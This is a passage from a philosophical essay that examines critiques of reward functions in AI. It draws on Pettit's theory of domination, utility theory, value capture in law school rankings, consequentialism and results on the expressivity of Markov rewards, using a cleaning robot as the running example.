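A reward function goes further than a nurse's chart, because its designer uses one formula to measure several things, put them on one scale and make the total a target. But she uses it to control the robot. Valuing a vase at fifty grams of dust gives her power over the vase's owner only if the owner can neither change that value nor switch the robot off.

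### Pettit's account of domination

In the best-known modern definition, by the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in some of the other's choices (quoted in Gädeke, *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, 2019). Pettit later wrote of "uncontrolled" rather than arbitrary power. Having this power over someone is domination even if nobody uses it. An enslaved person whose owner leaves him alone is still unfree, because the owner could interfere whenever he liked (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Domination*, 2018).

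On Pettit's view, only agents, meaning people and organised groups, can dominate or be dominated. Taken literally, this means nobody can dominate justice or friendship, only the people who care about them. Pettit was not writing about reward functions, and applying his definition to them shifts attention from the formula to the people who use it or are affected by it. A consultant who picks patients by instinct and answers to no one dominates them without using numbers. If the hospital publishes a scoring rule, and patients can appeal when the consultant ignores it, they depend less on his will.

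Measurement is sometimes the only way weaker people can hold stronger ones to account. As long as nobody tests the water below a chemical plant, its owners can discharge what they like and deny it. If villagers downstream find 12 milligrams of a solvent per litre below the outfall and none above it, they have evidence to take to court. They have described the river as a set of quantities, as a power company would, but they did it to protect the river and themselves.

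Audits for bias work in much the same way. A tenants' group might send a letting agency 200 pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. If the agency offers viewings to 120 applicants with one kind of name and only 80 with the other, someone it has turned away has evidence to support a suspicion of bias.

Such measurements limit power only if somebody outside can act on them. Pettit holds that self-restraint, however sincere, does not reduce domination, so a bank that audits its own lending and keeps the results to itself has done nothing for its applicants' freedom. By the same reasoning, if a company improved the reward for its triage system, patients would fare better but would still depend on the company's goodwill, as a slave depends on a gentle master's. Heideggerians who say that better rewards don't address the real problem could use this argument. Unlike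 claim 3, it implies a clear remedy, which is to give somebody outside the company the power to overrule it.

Some philosophers disagree with Pettit and think that systems can dominate people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions workplaces where algorithms assign tasks, cut paid hours and dismiss workers, who usually cannot contest the result. It also describes William Clare Roberts's reading of Marx, on which market forces dominate. A firm can challenge its rivals with a cheaper product, but doing so only reinforces the market.

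Shakeri says something similar about engineers who respond to a bad objective by calculating better. Roberts, however, can point out that competitors drive out firms that refuse to maximise profit. A critic of reward functions would need to find a comparable penalty for people who refuse to optimise. Warehouse workers face such a penalty, but a family can switch off its robot without one.

Theorists of domination also try to avoid what they call "cheap domination". If a definition is so broad that domination becomes unavoidable in social life, people can no longer complain of it as an injustice. A critic who treated every measurement as domination would have an extreme form of this problem, since even the villagers with their water samples would count as dominating.

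### What a utility number means

Critics might answer that the numbers misrepresent values no matter who holds the power. Assigning 0.7 to an evening with friends seems to treat the evening as an amount of some substance, like water behind a dam. Decision theorists usually give such numbers a different meaning, which comes from a construction John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

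Imagine a woman who would most like to spend Saturday with her sister (A), would next prefer a concert (B), and would least like to stay at home (C). Give A the number 1 and C the number 0. To find a number for the concert, offer her a gamble that gives her the day with her sister with some probability and otherwise leaves her at home. If she is indifferent between the concert and the gamble when that probability is 70 per cent, the concert gets 0.7, because

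$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone can be described in this way if their preferences meet four conditions. They must be able to compare any two options, and their preferences must never run in a circle. Mixing two gambles with the same third one must not change which they prefer. If they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C must be as good to them as B. Each option can then be given a number so that they always prefer the gamble with the higher expected number.

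The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Multiplying every number by 50 and adding 10 gives 60 for the sister, 45 for the concert and 10 for staying at home. The gamble still matches the concert, since $0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 10 = 45$. But the concert's number has gone from seven tenths of the sister's to three quarters, so neither fraction measures how much the woman values music. Similarly, 20°C is twice 10°C, but in Fahrenheit those temperatures are 68 and 50. On both of the woman's scales, the concert lies 70 per cent of the way from staying at home to seeing her sister.

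The numbers represent her choices. Her sister's company scores 1 because she prefers it, not the other way around. A monk who gave away everything he owned would also have a utility function if his preferences met the conditions, and nobody would say he sees the world as stock.

This defence only partly covers reward functions. The woman's utilities describe choices she would make anyway, whereas a designer uses a reward to produce behaviour the robot would not otherwise show. In RLHF, a reward model's scores first describe what raters chose, and developers then turn them into a target. Rewards are also more like amounts than utilities are, because designers add them up over time. The value of a Saturday need not be the sum of the values of its hours, since a film's ending can make its slow earlier parts worth sitting through.

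### Two careers

The critique is stronger against the condition that people can compare any two options, which Joseph Raz and other philosophers have challenged with the small-improvement argument. A woman trained as both a midwife and a violin maker has to choose between the two careers, and she thinks neither is better. She is sure that midwifery would be better with an extra £200 a year. If the two careers were exactly equal, the extra money should therefore settle her choice, but she is as torn as before.

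No set of numbers can represent her view. She thinks neither midwifery nor violin making is better, so their numbers would have to be equal. Midwifery with the extra money would need a higher number than midwifery alone, and therefore a higher number than violin making, but she doesn't think it is better than violin making. If she is right, the two careers are incommensurable, because they can't both be placed on a single scale.

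One reply is that she is only unsure, and that if she knew how each life would turn out, she would find one better by far more than £200. That probably explains many hard choices, but it is less convincing if she has spent ten years in each job and is still torn. Another reply is that she will choose one in the end, which shows that she values it at least as much as the other. But shoppers also choose between identical tins of soup, and their choice doesn't show that they rank one higher.

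The argument doesn't fully support Shakeri's claim that values are incommensurable. The woman can't rank these two careers, but she would rank either far above one she hated. Shakeri also seems to use "incommensurable" in a different sense when he writes that justice might demand "incommensurable respect for persons", which suggests that a bank shouldn't give up justice for accuracy, however much accuracy it would gain.

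Someone who always puts justice first, and considers accuracy only to break ties, can compare any two lending models. She therefore meets the first of the four conditions, but she violates the last because she would not accept any chance of injustice for the sake of accuracy. She has no rate of exchange between the two values. A critic who claims that values are both impossible to compare and wrong to trade needs a separate argument for each claim.

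### Keeping the scores apart

Some tasks can't be expressed by any single reward, and even when a task can be, a designer can keep the reward's components separate. For the cleaning robot, these might be grams of dust collected and number of objects broken. Suppose one routine collects 500 grams and breaks two objects, another collects 400 grams and breaks nothing, and a third collects 380 grams and breaks one object. The family can rule out the third routine because the second does better on both measures. The scores alone don't determine which of the first two routines to choose.

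The original formula, which subtracted fifty points for each breakage, gives both routines exactly 400 points, so one more gram of dust would put the first routine ahead. A family torn between a cleaner carpet and two intact vases would find it absurd to choose on the basis of one gram, just as the midwife would not choose on the basis of £200.

The designer could show the family both scores and let them pick a routine each month. She could also tell the robot to avoid breakages first and then collect as much dust as possible, or to collect at least 350 grams and ask the family to choose if several routines do. Each method has a drawback. A robot that gives vases absolute priority may refuse to enter any room that contains one, and a robot that has to swerve can't stop to ask. As Spizzirri pointed out, a system that acts must settle on one option somehow. But separate scores at least let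 the family see that a choice remains, and they can make it without pretending to have agreed on how much dust a vase is worth.

### The price of fairness

Shakeri's main example of a value that engineers have made tradable is the fairness constraint, such as the bank's 5-point limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates. If $L$ is the lending model's loss and $d$ is the gap, the bank's problem is

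$$\min L \quad \text{subject to} \quad d \le 0.05$$

He writes that this makes fairness commensurable with accuracy "via Lagrange multipliers". A Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the lowest possible loss rises as the bank tightens its limit. If the multiplier is 0.4, tightening the limit by 0.05, or 5 percentage points, raises the lowest possible loss by about $0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.02$.

To see whether this amounts to a trade, suppose that the lowest loss the bank can achieve at each gap is

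$$L(d) = 0.30 + 2(0.15 - d)^2$$

With no limit, the bank would choose a gap of 15 points. The limit holds the gap at 5 points, where the loss is 0.32 and the multiplier is $4 \times (0.15 - 0.05) = 0.4$. Closing the gap completely would raise the loss to 0.345. This increase of 0.025 is slightly more than the estimate of 0.02 because each further point of reduction adds more to the loss than the one before.

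The bank can measure how much accuracy it gives up for fairness, but the model may not exceed the 5-point fairness limit, however much accuracy the bank could gain. Similarly, a council may know that a lower speed limit outside a school adds 15 seconds to each journey, but drivers still can't buy the right to speed.

The bank would be making a real trade if it dropped the limit and instead minimised the loss plus 0.4 times the gap. With the present applicants, it would get the same model, with the same 5-point gap. But suppose the applicants change so that narrowing the gap raises the loss twice as much, and the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Under the limit, the gap stays at 5 points and the multiplier rises to 0.8. Under the penalty, the gap widens to 10 points, because the bank accepts a wider gap whenever each extra point reduces the loss by more than 0.4. Shakeri's description fits the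 penalty but not the limit.

He could reply that somebody chose 5 points rather than 0, probably with accuracy in mind, and that a manager who sees the tradeoff on a chart will be tempted to reopen the question. Both are likely, but the tradeoff exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and knowing it can also help the other side. Campaigners who learn that equal approval rates would raise the bank's loss by only 0.025 can ask why the bank refuses to equalize them.

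### What happened to American law schools

A person can measure a value without selling it or ruling over anyone. The best reply for the critique is that people who consult a number often come to obey it, and so fall into value capture. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) gives three conditions for this: a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; their surroundings present an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified or numerical one; and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. By "dominate", Nguyen means that the version outweighs their other reasons, so value capture doesn't require anyone to hold the kind of power Pettit describes.

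Nguyen's opening example is a holiday his relative took with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen contrasts this with controlled use of a proxy. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy might also count her steps, but after a few months she asks whether she does feel better, and keeps, changes or abandons the target accordingly. She may wear the same device and walk as far as the friends do, so measurement alone can't capture anyone.

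Controlled use may not last, however. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health and found years later that they had forgotten that goal. He also describes people whose stated values never change. An academic may still say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge her articles by how often they are cited. Asking her what she values would not reveal the change, but watching how she decides what to write next might.

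The effect of one ranking on American law schools is much better documented. U.S. News & World Report has ranked the schools every year since 1990, using a formula that combines opinion surveys and measures of performance. For *Fear of Falling*, Sauder and Espeland (2007) conducted 140 long interviews with law school administrators, academics and staff. They found that schools had moved money into marketing, to raise their opinion survey scores, and into scholarships for applicants who would raise the average test score.

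In *Rating the Rankings*, published in Contexts, the two sociologists report that schools spent less on scholarships for students in need. Careers staff had less time to advise students because they were tracking down every graduate's job status, and some felt torn between telling a student to wait for a better job and having her count as employed by the deadline. Many schools were spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on brochures, but one dean said he threw other schools' brochures straight into the recycling.

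Balkinization's *Foucauldian View of Law School Rankings* (2009) quotes the sociologists' conclusion that rankings "simultaneously seduce and coerce", and Nguyen treats the two effects separately. A school that fell in the rankings lost applicants and donations, so its dean had to respond even if the dean's own values hadn't changed. Nguyen's example of capture is the prospective students. In the online discussions the sociologists studied, most students seemed to care about the rank itself and skipped asking what they wanted from a legal education.

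The evidence of coercion is stronger than the evidence of capture. Sauder and Espeland showed statistically that rank affected how many people applied and enrolled. But an applicant who believes that employers care about rank will choose the higher-ranked school even if her values are intact, and Nguyen accepts that some students did this. It would be stronger evidence of capture if students still preferred the higher-ranked of two schools after learning that employers treated both schools alike.

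Nguyen gives another example, in which practical incentives seem to matter less. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to raise their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

To explain why institutions produce such numbers, Nguyen turns to *Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was the land needed to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people who knew the area could say how large it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant clerk can add up acres without knowing the soil. Offices can share numbers easily because somebody has already removed the local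 knowledge.

Shakeri also cites Porter on institutions' desire to appear objective. But Porter's history also supports the opposing view. He traced the rise of cost-benefit analysis among the US Army's engineers to pressure from outsiders who did not trust their judgement. The engineers fell back on rules of calculation because they lacked the power to insist on their own discretion.

Nguyen reaches a conclusion close to claim 3, that a better metric will not solve the problem. Large institutions need measures that are narrow, uniform and hard to alter, but those features make them a bad fit for one person's life. When he took up rock climbing, he was miserable trying to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, and began to enjoy it when he looked for elegant climbs instead. Unlike Shakeri, Nguyen explains why refinement fails and says when the drawbacks are acceptable. He thinks a crude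 target that everyone shares can be better than a thousand subtle ones for raising vaccination rates or cutting carbon emissions.

### What turns measurement into control?

About half a dozen prominent publications rank business schools, while U.S. News had something close to a monopoly on ranking law schools. Sauder and Espeland interviewed 30 business school administrators and heard about many of the same problems, including schools that gamed the figures. But the deans said that small changes in rank mattered less than at law schools, that they had more control over their reputations, and that outsiders were somewhat more sceptical of the rankings. Business schools were therefore measured more but controlled less, which is the opposite of what we should expect if measuring were a form of domination.

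That part of the research was small and relied on what deans said, but more recent work is consistent with it. Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (2026) describes Moos's study of how schools' results in different evaluations combine. Five combinations were associated with more student interest and one with less. Schools could attract students in more than one way, although the study doesn't show that the evaluations caused the interest.

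So it matters both whether people can turn to another measure and whether they can change the one they have. The editors of U.S. News chose the weights in their formula, and a dean who thought them arbitrary could do little about it. That comes close to domination in Pettit's sense, since the editors could damage a school by changing a weight. Yet Sauder and Espeland also found that the ranking gave students, alumni and others a new way to question deans' decisions, which limited the deans' power over other people.

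Abolishing the rankings would remove both effects. Sag (2024), in *Forward-Looking Academic Impact Rankings for U.S. Law Schools*, opposes this because there are more than 190 accredited law schools and people need some way to compare them. He would replace the reputation surveys with data on how often scholars cite a school's research. His ranking might well be more accurate, but applicants could defer to it just as completely. Contexts describes a website by the law professor Jeffrey Stake that lets applicants choose the weights themselves. An applicant who thinks reputation surveys are worthless can give them no weight. She is still calculating, so claim 3 would still apply to her, but nobody else controls the calculation.

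Even when people choose a target themselves, it can leave out things they care about. Nguyen describes how humanities departments at his university worked out shared goals to put to the administration. He would have liked to include creativity, but nobody could track it from year to year, so the group settled on targets such as 5 per cent more posts. He calls this value swamping: because a target has to work for a large group, it leaves out the subtler things its members value. A thousand households voting on a robot's reward would probably have the same problem.

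Nguyen's account also makes claim 5 more plausible than Shakeri did, though in a narrower form. People can't adopt a score they never see, and most chatbot users never see how the chatbot's reward model scores its answers. Developers who watch the scores rise every day are more exposed, as is a family whose robot comes with an app that rates the living room out of 100. If they glance at an 83, remember the half-finished railway on the carpet and leave it there, they are using the score. They have been captured by it if they clear the railway away every evening to reach 90 and no longer ask whether the child would like to finish it.

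## What would still be wrong with a perfectly specified reward?

Suppose someone gives the family a reward function that scores every possible state of the house, including the toy railway, exactly as the family would after thinking it over. Training then produces a cleaning robot that pursues only this score. Nobody could write such a reward, but imagining one separates the critique from the theory of proxy failure. The family that chose among 1,000 routines lost value because its scores were noisy. A perfect score has no noise, so Goodhart's law predicts no loss.

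If the critique adds anything to Goodhart's law, its defenders should be able to name a harm that remains when the reward is perfectly specified. Claim 3 still applies to such a reward, and claim 5 suggests that matters could even get worse. If the robot never gave a silly score, the family would lose its regular reminders to judge the room for itself.

### An accurate score can still do damage

In *Culture in the Code*, Sonja Schmer-Galunder questions the assumption that values make good targets once they are defined precisely enough. She thinks three things go wrong when a quantified value becomes a target. The optimiser takes the shortest path to the number and leaves behind what the value was about, maximising overshoots values that have a right amount, and a settled target closes off questions that people should keep asking. She identifies the first problem as Goodhart's law, and concedes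 in a footnote that AI systems optimise proxies for goals, which are themselves imperfect representations of values. A perfect reward would remove that first problem, so only her other two objections apply to it.

Her point about friendship, however, can be separated from Goodhart's law. Suppose a visit to a sick friend is worth 10 when the visitor comes out of concern and 2 when he comes to raise his friendship score, and suppose the score records these values accurately. If a man who has been visiting out of concern starts aiming at his score, it will fall from 10 to 2 per visit. The value of his visits falls by the same amount, so the score remains accurate, but he would have done better to ignore it.

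The complaint about right amounts is weaker. Schmer-Galunder points out that courage is an appropriate response to danger, and that taking as many risks as possible would not be courageous. But a system can maximise a score without maximising the thing it scores. If a widower likes about two hours of conversation a day with a chatbot, and $x$ is the number of hours, a designer can use the reward

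$$-(x-2)^2$$

This reward is 0 for two hours, −1 for one or three, and −9 for five, so a chatbot that maximises it will stop at two. The designer could also give the maximum reward for anything between one and a half and two and a half hours. The chatbot might still put great effort into raising its chance of landing in that range from 99 to 99.9 per cent, unless the reward also penalised the effort.

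Other values require respect, which can depend on how someone chose as well as on what happened. If two patients need the last hospital bed equally, many people would think it fairer for the doctor to draw lots than to give the bed to the patient the doctor likes better. If the outcome is worth 10 whoever gets the bed, the lottery has an expected score of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 10 = 10$, the same as favouritism. A reward based only on who gets the bed therefore can't give the lottery a higher score.

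The complaint about closing off questions is the hardest to assess. Spizzirri gives the example of an AI assistant trained to obtain its users' consent, which at the time means their explicit approval. Later, users grow attached to the assistant and approve things they would once have refused. People then need to ask whether approval has been manipulated, a question nobody needed to ask when the designers wrote the specification. He argues that regular retraining only replaces one fixed target with a newer one. That may not matter to a family whose tastes change over years, but it would if the assistant could change those tastes in a week.

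A perfect reward would already contain any distinction people later draw by reflecting on their values, provided that reflection only discovers values they already have. But people may partly create their values by deciding. A couple deciding whether to raise their children in a religion may not yet have an answer to discover. In that case, no reward function could be perfect on the question until they decided, and a designer who filled in an answer would be deciding for them.

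Researchers often leave such questions aside. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. They worry that developers who replace human raters with language models could close off other ways of contesting a system's values. But the fact that researchers often skip these questions does not show that optimisation prevents anyone from asking them.

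### Rewriting ethics as maximisation

An engineer can answer all these objections in the same way. If people care why a visitor came, how a doctor chose or whether a question stays open, the reward should include those things, and a reward that leaves them out is not perfectly specified.

Moral philosophers have argued about a similar move for decades. According to consequentialism, an act is right if no available alternative would have a better outcome. To "consequentialise" a rival theory is to rank outcomes so that maximising gives the same verdicts as the rival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the appeal is that a philosopher can keep the attractive part of consequentialism and avoid the counterintuitive verdicts of utilitarianism, its best-known version. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) proposes counting whatever the rival theory treats as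 relevant to whether an act is right as relevant to how good the outcome is. He argues that this works for any plausible theory.

For example, suppose a theory requires people to keep their own promises even when this leads someone else to break one. Anna has to choose between an outcome in which she breaks a promise and one in which Ben does. The theory requires her to choose the outcome in which Ben breaks his, so the recipe ranks that one higher for her. If Ben had to choose between the same two outcomes, the theory would require him to choose the one in which Anna breaks hers, so he needs a different ranking.

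Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories resist this treatment. He makes the idea of maximising the good precise and divides it into three conditions that a theory can violate. The theory about promises violates the condition that everyone must use the same ranking.

Treating right action as reward maximisation also rules out moral dilemmas. Some theories hold that a mother who can save only one of her two children does wrong whichever she saves, but on the maximising view, an agent who picks the best available option has done nothing wrong.

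The remaining condition, which Brown calls dominance, requires roughly that one ranking fit every set of options. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will choose a 100-gram slice over a 150-gram one, but will choose the 150-gram slice if there is also one of 200 grams. No single ranking of slices by weight produces both choices.

Brown's opponents can respond by describing the outcomes more finely, so that taking 150 grams when it is the largest slice is a different outcome from taking 150 grams when it isn't. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Dreier and Peterson with Portmore among those who think any plausible theory can be rewritten as a form of consequentialism. Part of the dispute is over what may go into a ranking. Portmore's recipe places few limits on this, while Brown's definition places several. Brown wants limits because, if every moral theory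 were a form of consequentialism, we would learn nothing about a theory from calling it consequentialist.

The parallel with rewards is close but incomplete. A reward function guides one system, so it can treat that system's own broken promises as especially bad without needing to suit anyone else. The mother's dilemma is harder to express in a reward function. A designer could score both options at −100 to mark each as wrong, but training would then produce the same choice as if both scored 0.

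### When every complaint is a misspecification

Engineers have their own version of the claim that everything is maximisation. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that people can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of people's preferences for this to hold. If the preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, it holds trivially. The reward for each step is the change that the step makes to the utility $u$ of the whole history $h$:

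$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history with step $t$ added. Suppose an evening is worth 4 after the first hour, 3 after the second and 10 after the third. The rewards are the changes in value, 4, −1 and 7, so they add up to the final value of 10.

A perfectly specified reward can be written for almost any behaviour. For example, a robot that faces the wall all day maximises a reward of 1 for doing so and 0 for anything else. So an engineer who says only that some reward would produce the right behaviour tells us as little about that behaviour as a Heideggerian who calls every calculation enframing.

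The engineer's reply becomes impossible to refute if "perfect" comes to mean "open to no complaint". If someone objects that the reward harmed a friendship, he can answer that it must have left friendship out. If adding friendship makes things worse, he can answer that the reward must have left out the harm of adding it. If he then counts both failures as evidence that better specification is the solution, he is treating objections as support. He can avoid this by saying which term is missing, adding it and predicting what will improve. He should also say beforehand which facts a reward may depend on, just as the critics should say beforehand what would count as leaving enframing.

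At least one complaint can't be fixed by adding a term to the reward. Shakeri fears that people will treat their own values as adjustable parameters. Suppose the family has a complete score for its home, and somebody remarks that the score would rise by 7 if they all cared less about the railway. Thinking about the railway that way is the harm, and it comes from having the score, whatever the robot does. A designer can subtract 10 points for this harm, but only from every routine alike. The same routine still scores highest, so the robot behaves as it did before.

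The robot might reduce the harm slightly, for example by keeping the score off the family's phones, and the reward could count that. Any remaining harm would be the same for every routine, so it would not make the reward's ranking of routines wrong. The reward would be correct, but the family should not have commissioned it. An engineer can fairly reply that the family should have compared life with and without the score before buying the robot. But then the objection is about whether to specify a reward at all, and a better reward doesn't answer it.

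### Two rooms and two ways round the table

When engineers limit what a reward may depend on, they usually allow only the current situation and the action taken in it, not how the system got there. Researchers call this a Markov reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no such reward can express certain simple tasks, such as always moving in the same direction across a grid when any of the four directions will do.

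A smaller example shows why. The cleaning robot switches between the kitchen and the hall at every step, whatever it does. Each room has a table, which the robot can pass on the left or right. The family doesn't mind which, as long as the robot uses the same side in both rooms, because a toddler can then learn to keep out of its way. "Always left" and "always right" should therefore both score higher than either way of mixing the two.

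Let $k$ be the extra reward for passing on the left rather than the right in the kitchen, and let $h$ now be the corresponding extra reward in the hall. Either can be negative. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the kitchen, the kitchen visits have a total weight of $1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots \approx 5.26$, and the hall visits about 4.74. The four routines score as follows relative to "always right".

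| Kitchen | Hall | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Left | Right | $5.26k$ |
| Right | Left | $4.74h$ |
| Left | Left | $5.26k + 4.74h$ |

The scores of the two consistent routines add up to $5.26k + 4.74h$, and so do the scores of the two mixtures. If both consistent routines scored higher than both mixtures, their sum would be larger, so no choice of numbers gives the family what it wants. If the designer makes the consistent routines tie, either one of the mixtures beats them both or all four routines tie.

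Abel and colleagues use the same case with the labels swapped in one room, and report that changing the discount factor or how actions lead from one state to another does not help. They also drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small artificial environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets were impossible to express, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. Their algorithm either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, so the designer of a small system can tell when adjusting the numbers further won't help.

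The family could settle for "always left". Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that an ordinary reward can make any single fixed routine of this kind the best one. They think the reward also has to rank imperfect behaviours correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one.

### What richer rewards can repair

The problem of the two rooms can be solved if the robot records the side on which it last passed a table, because the designer can then award a point each time it passes on the same side again. Both consistent routines then earn $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, and the mixtures, which switch sides at every step, earn nothing. Bowling and colleagues explain why this works. A Markov reward exists only if preferences meet a fifth condition, which implies that an earlier step can't reverse which of two continuations is better.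 The family's preferences violate this condition, because passing on the left in the hall is better after a left in the kitchen and worse after a right. The record removes the conflict by making the last side part of the robot's current situation.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) uses several scores with a minimum for each. In Miura's example, adapted to the robot, the first score gives a point for passing on the left in the kitchen or on the right in the hall. "Always left" then totals 5.26, "always right" totals 4.74, and the mixtures total 10 and 0. The first score must be at least 2. The second score is the negative of the first and must be at least −8, so the first cannot exceed 8 and only the consistent routines pass.

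But a robot that tosses a coin at every table also passes, with an average of 5, although the toddler could never predict it. Miura's theorem implies that no number of extra scores would exclude this robot, because on average it passes the tables on each side in each room exactly as often as a robot that tosses a coin once and sticks to the result. The reward with memory distinguishes them, giving 4.5 to the robot that tosses at every table and 9 to the one that tosses once.

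Some problems remain even with memory. Suppose the family wants the robot to collect an average of at least 350 grams of dust a day and, once it meets that target, to leave as many quiet hours as possible. The family therefore prefers 350 grams and 2 quiet hours to 340 grams and 6 quiet hours. If a quiet hour is worth $w$ grams of dust, then $350 + 2w$ must exceed $340 + 6w$, so $w$ must be below 2.5. But the family also prefers 360 grams and 4 quiet hours to 400 grams and 3, which requires $w$ to be above 40, so no single weight can represent both preferences.

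Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace several rewards only if it is a weighted sum of them, which rules out most ways of specifying "enough" of something. Giving the robot a record of the day's dust wouldn't help, because the requirement concerns an average over all the days it might have. Other algorithms can handle such requirements directly by keeping the two totals separate during training. These repairs give defenders of claim 3 little support, because they all involve more calculation. But they do mean that "put it in the reward" is sometimes bad advice, even when the designer knows exactly what people want.

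A single reward also can't always tell a robot to keep its options open. One way to give that instruction is to require that the robot always be able to return to where it started. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, because they depend on what the robot could do as well as on what it does. In one house, a designer can find every place the robot couldn't get back from, such as the bottom of the cellar steps, and subtract points for going there. In another house the cellar may have a ramp, and the same penalty would be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward can express such an instruction in every environment, because the reward doesn't depend on which moves are possible. They suggest letting it depend on a description of what each action can lead to, and some existing methods for avoiding side effects already do something similar. The designer could then write one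 rule for both houses, but the robot would need to learn about the ramp before it could apply the rule correctly.

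## Does the critique tell anyone what to build instead?

An engineer working on the cleaning robot could agree with all of Shakeri's paper and might still not know what to do differently. Feenberg raised this problem before anyone applied Heidegger to modern machine learning. He writes that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's critique, like Heidegger's, offers "no concrete criteria for changing technology".

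Feenberg poses a dilemma for Heidegger about whether enframing is an attitude towards devices or part of how people design them. If it is an attitude, people could free themselves from it without changing a single device, and Feenberg thinks a generation of environmental campaigning has refuted that idea. A factory that pollutes a river keeps polluting it even if its owners come to feel differently about the river. If enframing is part of the design, Heidegger's readers can expect him to say what a better design would be like. Feenberg finds only a hint of this in Heidegger's dislike of the way modern technology stores up energy, which suggests preferring technologies that don't. As a design rule, that would count against a hospital's emergency batteries. Heidegger also rejected a return to older techniques, so Feenberg concludes that Heidegger offers little more than a change of attitude.

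People who make this objection may be asking the critic for an alternative, or only for a way to tell which of two designs is better. The critic can refuse the first request much more easily than the second.

### Does a critic owe anyone an alternative?

A critic can show that a method is flawed without designing a replacement. Philip Agre, who earned a doctorate in AI at MIT and later became a social scientist, was told for years that he had to offer one. In a memoir of his attempts to reform the field, Agre (1997) recalls pressing Heidegger on colleagues, who answered that if his ideas were any good, he could use them to write better programs.

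He came to think this unfair. If every paper has to end with a new working system, many sound criticisms will never appear in print. AI researchers also made scientific claims about what knowledge or learning is, but answered objections as engineers, by pointing to systems that worked. Their vocabulary left little room for disagreement. "Planning" had a narrow technical meaning and another so broad that any orderly behaviour counted, so anyone who wrote a program that did without plans would hear that it was executing a plan after all.

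Critics of reward functions face the same difficulty. Almost any behaviour maximises some reward function, so if a designer built a robot without one, people could still describe the robot as maximising one.

Critics still need to compare designs. Claim 3, that every method that calculates stays within enframing, comes close to implying that all designs are equally unsound, which would not help anyone choose between them. If Heidegger's ideas can guide design, the evidence should be in what people have built with them.

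### A program for keeping promises

In 1986 the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which drew on Heidegger to argue against seeing the mind as a symbol processor. They also developed an email program called the Coordinator. *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) explains that the program's design treats language as a form of action. An employee who wanted a report by Friday labelled her message as a request and entered the date. Her colleague could promise the report, refuse or make a counter-offer, and the program tracked the commitments people had yet to fulfil.

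Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, objected that this carried "an agenda of discipline and control" over employees. In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), she points out that people often work out what they mean as they talk, and that a listener's response can change it. "Could the report be ready by Friday?" might be a request or just a question, and the sender may prefer to leave that open until the reply comes, but the Coordinator's menu made the sender choose first. Suchman also noticed that the program's designers reported most success where employees were already confident of their position and power, and concluded that it helped to reproduce the existing order. According to other reports, users took up some features and ignored the rest, so the program may have succeeded less because of the theory than because people could easily adapt it.

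Her complaint resembles claim 1, because the menu fixed in advance what a message could count as. The categories came from the speech act theory of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, not from Heidegger, but Winograd and Flores adopted them even though they had read Heidegger.

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with the story of his grandfather, who ran a small business out of his pocket, taking money out to pay for goods and putting customers' money back in. As the business grew, he had to keep accounts, which force everyone to use the same categories. Winograd thought the useful question was where such categories are appropriate. His customers had much more success using the technology to manage engineering design changes in a large factory division than to organise researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He inferred that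 explicit structure helps people who already work with forms but feels like an imposition to those who have worked informally.

That rule does rank designs, and other people can test it. But it came from watching customers, and someone who had never read Heidegger could have found it. Winograd also agreed that the people whose work the categories describe should help to define them. Suchman (1995) wrote that her main concern was who gets to define the categories. It is also worth asking who gets to set the robot's exchange rate of fifty grams of dust to a vase.

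### Pengi and the rabbit

Agre and his fellow student David Chapman took more from Heidegger. Most AI programs of the time made a plan and then carried it out. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that instead decided what to do at each moment as it played a video game in which penguins kick deadly blocks of ice at each other.

Pengi represented roles, such as "the block coming towards me", rather than keeping a list of blocks with their positions. Different blocks could fill the same role at different times. Agre modelled this on Heidegger's distinction between a hammer in use, which a carpenter hardly notices, and a hammer examined as an object with a weight and a shape.

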